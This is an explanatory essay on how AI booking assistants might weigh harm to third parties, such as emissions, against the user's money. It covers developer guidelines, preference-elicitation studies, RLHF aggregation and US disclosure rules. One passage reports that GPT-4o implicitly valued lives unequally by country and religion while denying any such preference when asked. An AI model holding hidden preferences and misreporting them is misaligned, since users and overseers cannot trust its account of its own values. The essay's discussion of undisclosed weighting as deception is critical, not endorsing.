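The lack of a formula is deliberate. Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, because rules can fail in situations nobody foresaw when writing them. It also recognises that rules are more predictable and easier to check, and favours them where mistakes would be severe or judgment may be unreliable. The drawback of relying on judgment is that nobody can work out from the constitution whether Claude should spend $150 of a user's money to avoid 0.3 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

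Other passages are relevant to the flight but don't settle the choice. Anthropic holds Claude to a higher standard for actions it takes on its own initiative than for those a user requests, so choosing the dirtier flight unprompted would need more justification than booking it on instruction. Claude should also respect users' decisions about their own lives and avoid moralising when nobody has asked for ethical guidance, but it is disputed whether a flight that harms other people is purely the user's own business.

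OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The October 2025 edition, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), discusses harm to outsiders as a possible result of mistakes, such as when an assistant gives out false and damaging information about someone that then spreads on social media. The document advises limiting side effects, expressing uncertainty and staying within bounds. An assistant that books a flight correctly makes no such mistake, but the flight's emissions still harm people.

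OpenAI updated the Model Spec in August 2026. The main changes described in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern teenagers, false premises and a model's honesty about its own limits. None concerns how to divide harm among third parties.

### Trading lives between countries

Even if a developer writes down no weights, researchers can try to infer them from a model's choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of short descriptions of the world and asked which they would prefer, with instructions to answer only "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each model the same question ten times and swapped the order of the options. Their main experiments covered 18 open-source models and five proprietary ones, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2. These models are several generations old, so current ones may choose differently.

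Because a model doesn't always give the same answer, Mazeika and colleagues treat the utility of each outcome as a random quantity with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model chooses outcome x over outcome y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

The cumulative normal distribution, Φ, turns the gap between the means into a probability, which is 50 percent when the means are equal. The researchers choose the means and variances that best fit all of a model's answers.

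To compare countries, they estimated the utility of different numbers of lives in each one and fitted a curve:

U_X(N) = a_X · ln(N) + b_X

Here N is the number of lives in country X. The slope a_X describes how strongly the model responds to that number, and b_X is the utility of a single life there. The exchange rate between two countries is the number of lives in one that has the same utility as a single life in the other. If both countries have the same slope *a*, the number of lives in country X that equals one life in country Y is

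exp[(b_Y − b_X) / a]

For GPT-4o, about ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life. The model also valued American lives well below Chinese ones, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. In a separate comparison by religion, about ten Christian lives had the same utility as one atheist's life. Mazeika and colleagues observe that the same model may deny favouring any country when asked directly.

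Pakistan, China and the United States rank in the order that an income weight would give them. The ratio for Japan does not fit, because at η = 1.4 a weight of ten requires a fivefold gap in income, and Americans are far less than five times as rich as the Japanese. For deaths the gap would have to be far larger, since equity weighting made even a death in Somalia count only about five times as much as an American one. An income weight also takes no account of religion.

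Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models have similar preferences. They suspect that overlapping training data is the cause, but they did not test this.

None of these ratios can be converted into an estimate of η. The fitted curve has the same logarithmic form as the utility function at η = 1, but its variable is the number of lives, not income. Mazeika and colleagues ran one experiment with money, in which models chose between $1,000 now and other amounts up to five years later. The experiment measures impatience and does not compare rich and poor recipients.

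### How much the ratios depend on the method

The formula can produce a ratio of ten from a weak preference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one life in Japan has a utility 0.23 higher than one life in the United States. If the slope is 1, about 1.3 American lives equal one Japanese life. If the slope is 0.1, the same gap gives a ratio of ten. With a variance of 1 for each outcome, a model with that gap would choose one Japanese life over one American life only 56 percent of the time. GPT-4o's preference may have been much firmer, but a high exchange rate can mean either that a model strongly favours one country or that the number of people at stake has little effect on its choices.

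The second possibility would itself matter for diffuse harms, because their size depends almost entirely on how many people they affect. On a logarithmic curve, going from 10 lives to 100 adds the same utility as going from one to 10. A model that maximised expected utility on this curve would be indifferent between saving 10 people for certain and an even chance of saving either one or 100, although the gamble saves about 50 on average. The penalty formula, by contrast, gives the hundredth person's loss the same weight as the first person's.

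The exchange rate may also change with the number of lives. If the slope for Japan were 10 percent lower than the slope for the United States, a rate of ten American lives per Japanese life when one Japanese life is at stake would fall to about five per Japanese life when a thousand are.

The results are also difficult to interpret because models had to choose between two outcomes. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to pick A regardless of which outcome was listed there, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick B. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference, and averaging over both orders turns it into a 50 percent probability. Averaging also let them predict other choices better, which gives their interpretation some support. However, a model that considers two lives equal can give the same answers in this test as a model that would refuse to rank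 them. Distinguishing between them would require a third option, such as "neither".

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the wording mattered. They translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the request, relabelled the options and placed the questions inside long software tasks. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini remained highly correlated across these versions, so superficial changes in wording do not explain the overall results. But the study's outcomes range from receiving $10 to an asteroid striking the Earth. A model can rank such different outcomes consistently even if its ranking of two similar ones changes, so a high overall correlation doesn't guarantee a stable exchange rate between lives in Japan and lives in the United States.

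They also tried to replace a model's preferences with better ones. A larger model simulated American citizens, using profiles based on census data that included household income, and six of these citizens voted on each question. The researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to match the votes, which raised its agreement with the majority from 73.2 to 90.6 percent.

Each simulated citizen had one vote, regardless of income. But people outside the United States had none, even though some of the outcomes affect them, so the choice of members partly settled who had standing. The votes were also based on a model's estimate of what Americans think, which may differ from what Americans would decide after a real discussion.

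### Weights from preference training

Developers make a similar choice when they train a model on human judgments. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare pairs of responses and the developer trains the model on their pooled answers. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that pooling gives each annotator an implicit weight.

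They assume that an annotator's utility from a response is a weighted sum of the response's features. If one response gives the annotator *d* more utility than the other, the annotator chooses it with probability

σ(d) = e^d / (1 + e^d)

Pooled training has the same average effect on each person as a lottery that, for each query, picks one of the people who labelled it and follows that person's choice. The proof requires the training queries to resemble those the model receives in use. A developer who knew everyone's utilities could instead choose welfare weights openly and maximise the weighted sum.

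An annotator who supplies 5 percent of the labels on a question has a 5 percent chance of deciding it. This share acts as the annotator's weight, whether or not the developer thought about it.

The lottery also gives too little weight to strong preferences. Suppose ten people label the choice between the short cut and the main road. Nine are drivers who each gain one unit of utility from the short cut, and the tenth is a resident who loses 20. The short cut lowers total utility by 11, so a developer who maximised the sum would always recommend the main road. But each driver chooses the short cut 73 percent of the time, and the resident almost never does. Because the resident can do no more than vote against it every time, however large the loss, a model trained on their pooled answers recommends it about 66 percent of the time.

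Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a lottery with fixed weights can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible total. The worst case requires a small minority with very strong preferences and a large majority with weak opposing ones. They did not find this pattern in four sets of real judgments, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, and the loss in those sets was limited.

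Unlike equity weights, these weights apply to the people who judge, who are often not the people harmed. When someone labels which patient should get a kidney, the method measures how well the model satisfies the labeler's opinion, not the patient's welfare. A farmer in Bangladesh who never labels anything has no weight of his own, so his losses count only as far as annotators care about them.

A developer couldn't create equity weights just by recruiting more poor annotators. That would give poor people's opinions more weight on every question, including which flight to book. Because a dollar matters more to them, poor annotators might favour the cheaper flight more often than rich ones, and the trained model would then do less to protect people from emissions.

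Wojtowicz and colleagues also offer a way to protect people deliberately, in which the developer sets a minimum level of welfare for each person and finds the model that does best overall while keeping everyone above their minimum. This is mathematically equivalent to adding weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. The added weight depends on how badly they would otherwise fare, not on their income, so a rich person whom the model would harm gets extra weight, while a poor person it already serves well gets none. A developer could also set a minimum for a group, such as people on low incomes.

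Researchers compared ways of combining the chatbot judgments of 2,387 annotators. Pooled training and maximising total utility both left some annotators worse off than choosing between responses at random would have. Setting minimum welfare levels prevented anyone from falling below them, but average welfare fell as the minimums rose. Most annotators needed no protection, and the drop in average welfare came from protecting the few who did.

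All these results depend on describing people's preferences with a fixed set of features. If the features leave out something people care about, such as who bears the harm from a booking, the guarantees do not cover it. Wojtowicz and colleagues do not say who should choose the weights, but they point out that developers already choose them implicitly by deciding whose judgments to collect.

### From test answers to bookings

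None of these experiments involved an assistant spending a user's money, so they are not evidence of how one acts when it books or buys something. Mazeika and colleagues came closest when they asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire. The largest models gave the answer with the highest estimated utility a little over 60 percent of the time. The models' forced choices therefore often failed to predict their open-ended answers, even when no tools or money were involved.

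A real booking adds the user's instructions, the developer's guidance and a list of prices, but it rarely includes information about who the emissions will harm. GPT-4o's ranking of countries could affect its choice of flight only if the model connected the flight to deaths in particular places and gave those deaths some weight against the fare.

Researchers could measure an assistant's equity weights more directly by changing only the income of the people harmed. In the residential street example, they could tell the assistant that the short cut does $10 of harm in total and vary how much time it saves the driver. Suppose the assistant accepts the short cut once it saves more than $10 worth of time if the residents have the median income, and more than $26 worth if they have half of it. The second group's implied weight is 2.6 times the first group's. If p is the value of time saved at which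 the assistant switches and y is the residents' income, then

η = ln(p_poor / p_median) / ln(y_median / y_poor)

which gives about 1.4. This figure would be comparable with the η in economics, because both describe how the weight on a dollar of harm changes with income. It would also be unaffected by an assistant's general preference for its user. If the assistant counted all harm to third parties at half its value, it would switch at $5 and $13, and the estimate of η would be the same.

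The prompt would have to state the harm in dollars for both streets. Otherwise the assistant might assume that poorer residents have thinner windows or worse health, and the researchers would mistake a larger estimate of harm for a larger weight. They would also need to run the test through a working navigation or booking tool, since what an assistant says about fairness may differ from what it does when a user wants to get home.

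## Should a commercial assistant apply such weights for its users?

A company should not apply equity weights to its users' purchases without telling them, but it can reasonably offer weights that users see and control. A company that hid the weights would be spending customers' money on a contested view of distributive justice, and in the United States this might count as deception. Leaving the weights out is also a problem, because the people harmed have no say in how the product works.

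In the earlier example, the two flights differ by $150 and 0.3 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The penalty for the extra emissions is $57 without equity weights and $390 with them, so the assistant books the cleaner flight only if it uses the weights. The user then pays $150 more because of the value that somebody at the company chose for η.

### Loyalty to the user

People use an assistant to get what they want. If a travel agent kept charging his clients for more expensive flights out of concern for farmers in Bangladesh, even clients who shared his concern might object that he was spending their money.

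Defenders of a penalty can reply that loyalty has limits. Anthropic compares its model to a contractor who must obey safety codes. That comparison supports giving third parties some protection, but it offers less support for a company choosing its own equity weights, because a public authority writes the building code and every rival contractor has to follow it.

A developer can also respect the assistant's loyalty to its user by scaling down the whole penalty for harm to others, which doesn't change how a dollar lost by a poor victim compares with a dollar lost by a rich one. Loyalty is therefore a reason to keep the penalty small, but it doesn't settle how much weight each victim's losses should get relative to the others'.

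### The lack of a public mandate

Voters can't remove the staff who set the parameter η inside a product, as they can a government whose weights they dislike. On Prest and colleagues' figures, raising η from 1 to 2 raises the average weight on carbon damage from about 4 to more than 25.

One reply is that nobody voted for a weight of one either, and that choosing it also means taking a side between rich and poor. Another is that a national vote would exclude most of the people harmed by the emissions, because they live in other countries. Both replies are correct, but they show only that no option has a full mandate. A company could still gain some legitimacy by using figures that a public body has published and defended. Germany has such figures for carbon. The United States withdrew its guidelines on weights and never had a weighted carbon value.

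### Concealment

If an assistant recommends a more expensive flight because of a hidden equity weight, the user may never see the cheaper one, or may assume that the recommended flight has better connections. The obvious remedy is to tell users about the weight. American rules already favor disclosure, although none of them was written with equity weights in mind.

The most specific rules cover what the federal government buys. In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). It allows agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers may not intentionally encode "partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

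The order's main example of an ideology is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", which it describes in terms of race and sex. It does not mention income weights or define an ideological judgment. An agency could plausibly classify the choice of η as an ideological judgment, because American administrations have disagreed sharply about it. In principle, the agency could classify a weight of one the same way.

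The exception for visible judgments matters more than the definition. It covers a weight that the traveller sets, because the user has prompted it, and a weight shown next to the fare, because it is readily accessible. The order also lets vendors meet the neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model.

In December 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) told agencies to write both principles into every new contract for a language model, whatever its intended use. That would include a travel assistant. The Department of Energy (2026) has passed the requirement on to its contracting staff. Vendors must supply their acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or system, resources for users and a way to report violations. An agency may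 also ask for system prompts and the results of bias tests. Vought's guidance exempts national security systems and AI that a contractor happens to use for its own administration. It lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's purchasing, has since adopted a milder clause for its own contracts. It applies to new solicitations from 19 October 2026. An earlier draft required models to be neutral and nonpartisan. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), the final clause asks for "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity when users seek factual information or analysis. A user who asks an assistant to book a flight is arguably seeking neither. But FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the government may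 still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, reports that some commenters on the drafts are relieved but worry about how the clause will work in practice.

One requirement in the clause could expose a hidden weight. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* explains that a system that works through intermediate steps must give the government a summary of the steps it records. A penalty that an assistant calculates and records as a separate step should appear in that summary, but a preference the model learned in training would not, because the clause does not require an explanation of the model's internal reasoning.

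None of these purchasing rules applies to an assistant sold to the public. The executive order expresses reluctance to regulate how models work in the private market. The relevant law in that market is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices.

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces that law, proposed a policy statement on companies that steer a model's outputs away from what users ask for or expect. A company's reasons make little difference. Mondaq's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* lists pressure from state laws, public controversy and the developer's own policy preferences among the motives the FTC has in mind. An equity weight chosen by the developer would seem to fall under the last.

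The FTC would apply its usual test for deception. Mondaq's *The FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026) sets out the three parts: a representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead, the consumer must be acting reasonably, and the matter must be material to the consumer's decision. If a user asks for the best-value flight and the assistant silently books the one that costs $150 more, the user could reasonably assume that the assistant had weighed only price and convenience, and $150 is enough to change most people's choice. A hidden penalty with every weight set to one could also be deceptive if it led the assistant to book a flight that cost $40 more. The legal risk therefore comes from the undisclosed penalty, and equity weights increase that risk by making the penalty large enough to change more bookings.

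The statement is only a proposal, and DiResta's *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation* still describes it as one. The statement's examples mostly concern distorted answers to factual questions, so applying it to a booking would extend it. Errors caused by a model's technical limits would not count as deception. But developers already have to avoid false advertising. Sayyed (2026), who criticises parts of the proposal, agrees that AI products are not exempt from Section 5 and cites several cases in which the FTC acted on false claims about them. A company that promised to find the lowest fare while its assistant subtracted a carbon penalty would be taking a risk whether or not the FTC adopts the statement.

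Under the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), truthful statements about a model's aims may be enough to avoid deception. National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* adds that a single notice later buried in fine print probably would not be enough, and that the notice must be more prominent the further the product departs from what users expect. Misleading a "significant minority" of consumers can be a violation. An assistant could meet this standard by showing, at each booking, that the flight costs $150 more and that the current settings value the avoided emissions at $390.

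The proposal has many opponents. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. The ACLU (2026) objects on First Amendment grounds, though it accepts that only some uses of AI count as protected speech. Spending a user's money on a flight looks like one of the weaker candidates for that protection. NCLC's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, written on behalf of low-income clients, rejects the idea that removing bias from a system deceives anyone. That dispute is about discrimination. When National Law Review's *Caught in the Middle* describes companies putting "equity" ahead of accuracy, it also means avoiding discriminatory outcomes, not weighting dollars by income.

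### Users' incomes and unequal treatment

To treat users consistently, the penalty must depend on their incomes, so the assistant would have to ask for them or guess. Many people would rather not tell a travel app what they earn, and those who did would have a reason to understate it, since reporting a lower income would get them cheaper bookings. Guessing from a postcode or past purchases avoids the question but leads to mistakes that the user cannot see or correct.

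The data would also be valuable to sellers. In September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said the agency was preparing to study companies that use personal data to charge people different prices. He named airlines among the businesses that concern him most. A user with a high income would also pay more under equity weights because of what the software knew about them, even though the assistant does not set fares. Ferguson also suggested that developers who instruct an AI agent would be liable for the harm it does. On that view, a company could not blame the assistant for a weight the company had built in.

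Even if the assistant has accurate income data, some users will object to unequal treatment. For the same trip, it would book a user who earns a quarter of the American median income on the flight that saves $150, and a user who earns the median on the cleaner flight. Supporters of weights can answer that an equal charge is a larger sacrifice for the poorer user, and that income taxes follow the same principle. This is a good answer about fairness, but a tax authority works under published rules and taxpayers can contest its decisions, and the assistant lacks these safeguards.

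A developer can avoid most of these problems by letting users name a price per tonne in their own money. Someone on a low income can choose a low price without explaining why. The drawback is that a rich user can do the same.

### Losing customers

A user who notices the extra $150 can switch to an assistant that ignores emissions. The company then loses a customer, and the emissions happen anyway. Worse, the company loses its influence over that user's other bookings.

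Suppose an assistant handles 200 bookings. The cleaner flight costs $150 more in half of them and $30 more in the other half, and each cleaner flight avoids 0.3 tonnes of emissions. With a penalty of $57, the assistant chooses the cleaner flight only when it costs $30 more, which avoids 30 tonnes. With a penalty of $390, it always chooses the cleaner flight, which avoids 60 tonnes if no users leave. If users with either kind of booking leave at the same rate and switch to an assistant that ignores emissions, the larger penalty avoids less than the smaller one once more than half of them have left.

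A company could try to keep customers by applying the weight only where they wouldn't notice, but it would again be hiding the weight from them. A rule binding every assistant would remove both the competitive problem and the lack of a mandate. Until such a rule exists, a developer has to accept that the penalty can achieve only as much as users will tolerate without leaving.

### The case for acting

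Companies improve their products using ratings, complaints and cancellations, all of which come from users who want cheap and convenient trips. The farmer who loses a crop is not a user, so the company gets no such feedback from him. If the company waits for demand before it considers him, it will probably never do so, and the assistant's default will go on favouring its users.

Scale strengthens this argument, although it leaves the ratio of cost to avoided harm unchanged. Over a million bookings like the one above, choosing the cleaner flight would cost users $150 million and avoid 300,000 tonnes. Those tonnes do $57 million of harm at $190 each and $390 million at the weighted figure. At this scale the right choice is more valuable and a mistake more harmful. If η is wrong, the same error would affect every booking, whereas a million people choosing for themselves would at least make different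 mistakes.

A plane burns almost as much fuel with one seat empty, so a single passenger who switches flights avoids much less than the average emissions per seat. But an assistant that shifts many passengers to other flights can change which planes and routes airlines find profitable. Its developer can therefore prevent harm that an individual traveller could not, which is a reason to expect more of the developer than of the traveller.

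### Products that already steer or inform

Map services and flight searches already use two milder methods that don't need equity weights. Google Maps can suggest a more fuel-efficient route by default when it takes about as long as the fastest one, and drivers can turn this preference off. Google Flights shows an emissions estimate beside each fare and leaves the choice to the traveller.

The map feature suggests that a company can openly build concern for emissions into a default. But the driver loses a minute or two at most and also saves fuel, so accepting that route doesn't show that the same person would accept a real sacrifice, such as letting an assistant spend $150.

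The flight label puts money and emissions side by side. To measure its effect, a company would have to show it to a random half of its users and compare their bookings with the other half's. Counting low-emission bookings would not be enough, because a direct flight often emits less and is also more convenient, so people would choose many of these flights without a label. The company should also record how many users leave, since those who remain may be the ones who already cared about emissions.

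A fair survey question would also state the price of considering other people, such as $150 to avoid 0.3 tonnes, because it is easy to agree with the principle when no price is mentioned. Someone who says yes may care about the climate but have no view on distribution, so the answer would not show support for equity weights. To test for that support, researchers would have to describe the same harm falling on richer and poorer people and ask whether users would pay more to protect the poorer group.

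### Six designs for one flight

The table applies six designs to the same choice. The German row treats the saving as €150 and uses the two official values for emissions in 2025, €345 and €990 a tonne. None of the designs, as shown, requires the assistant to know the user's income.

| Design | Flight booked | Who judges how harm to the poor counts |
|---|---|---|
| No equity weight, $190 a tonne | Cheaper | The developer, by default |
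| Official German value | Cheaper at €345, cleaner at €990 | A government agency |
| Disclosed fixed weight, $1,300 a tonne | Cleaner | The developer, openly |
| Weight set by the user | Cleaner if the user's price is above $500 a tonne | The user |
| Weights used to inform or break ties | Cheaper, unless the user decides otherwise | Mostly the user |
| Limit on severe harms | Cheaper | Nobody, for a harm this diffuse |

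Leaving out equity weights keeps the penalty small and easy to explain. The assistant still avoids emissions when doing so costs less than $57, and it needs no theory of what a dollar is worth to different people. But poor people, who bear much of the damage, lose the extra protection the weights would give them. An assistant with no penalty at all would book the same flight here, but it would also take the dirtier flight to save $5.

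A developer who uses an official value can cite a government source when asked where the number came from. However, Germany's two values are based on different discounting of the future and lead to opposite bookings, so the developer would still have to choose between them. Official values also apply only in the country that sets them and can change after an election. A vendor to the US government would have to disclose any change it made to a model to comply with a foreign government's requirements, as MeriTalk notes, though voluntarily adopting the German table may not count as such a change.

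If the developer discloses a fixed weight, critics can check it and customers who dislike it can go elsewhere. But the developer is still deciding for everyone, so it directly faces the question of whether it has a mandate to do so. A uniform price per tonne will also be wrong for some users, even if disclosed, because the right penalty depends on the user's income.

Letting the user set the weight meets more of the objections than any other design. The assistant is carrying out the user's wishes, and the user both prompts the judgment and can see it, which fits the exception in the executive order. Few people have a view on η, so the setting should be a price per tonne, with a short explanation of what the weighted and unweighted figures mean. The weakness is that third parties get only the weight users choose to give them. Many users will probably never open the settings, so the developer's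 default will apply to most bookings, and the developer will have to justify it.

Users lose almost nothing if an assistant uses equity weights only to inform them or to break ties. For carbon, though, the weights don't change how a tie is broken. If two flights cost the same, the assistant would choose the one with lower emissions at any positive price per tonne. Equity weights change the choice only when the options harm different people.

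Suppose two routes take equally long. One does $8 of harm on a street where residents have half the reference income, and the other does $10 on a street where they have twice the reference income. Without weights, the assistant uses the poorer street. At η = 1.4, the harms count as about $21 and $4, so it uses the richer one. The driver loses nothing, but the residents of the richer street, who never see the settings, have a serious complaint. To avoid $8 of harm on the poorer street, the assistant would keep sending cars past their homes until each trip did about $56 of harm there.

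A limit on severe harms replaces the calculation with a ban on certain actions, such as taking a route that would put a pedestrian in serious danger. People who disagree about η can accept the same limit, and it protects rich and poor alike. But it doesn't restrict the flight, because 0.3 tonnes doesn't severely harm any one person. If the developer applied the limit to total harm instead, it would have to add up losses to people with very different incomes, and so decide how much weight to give a dollar lost by each person.
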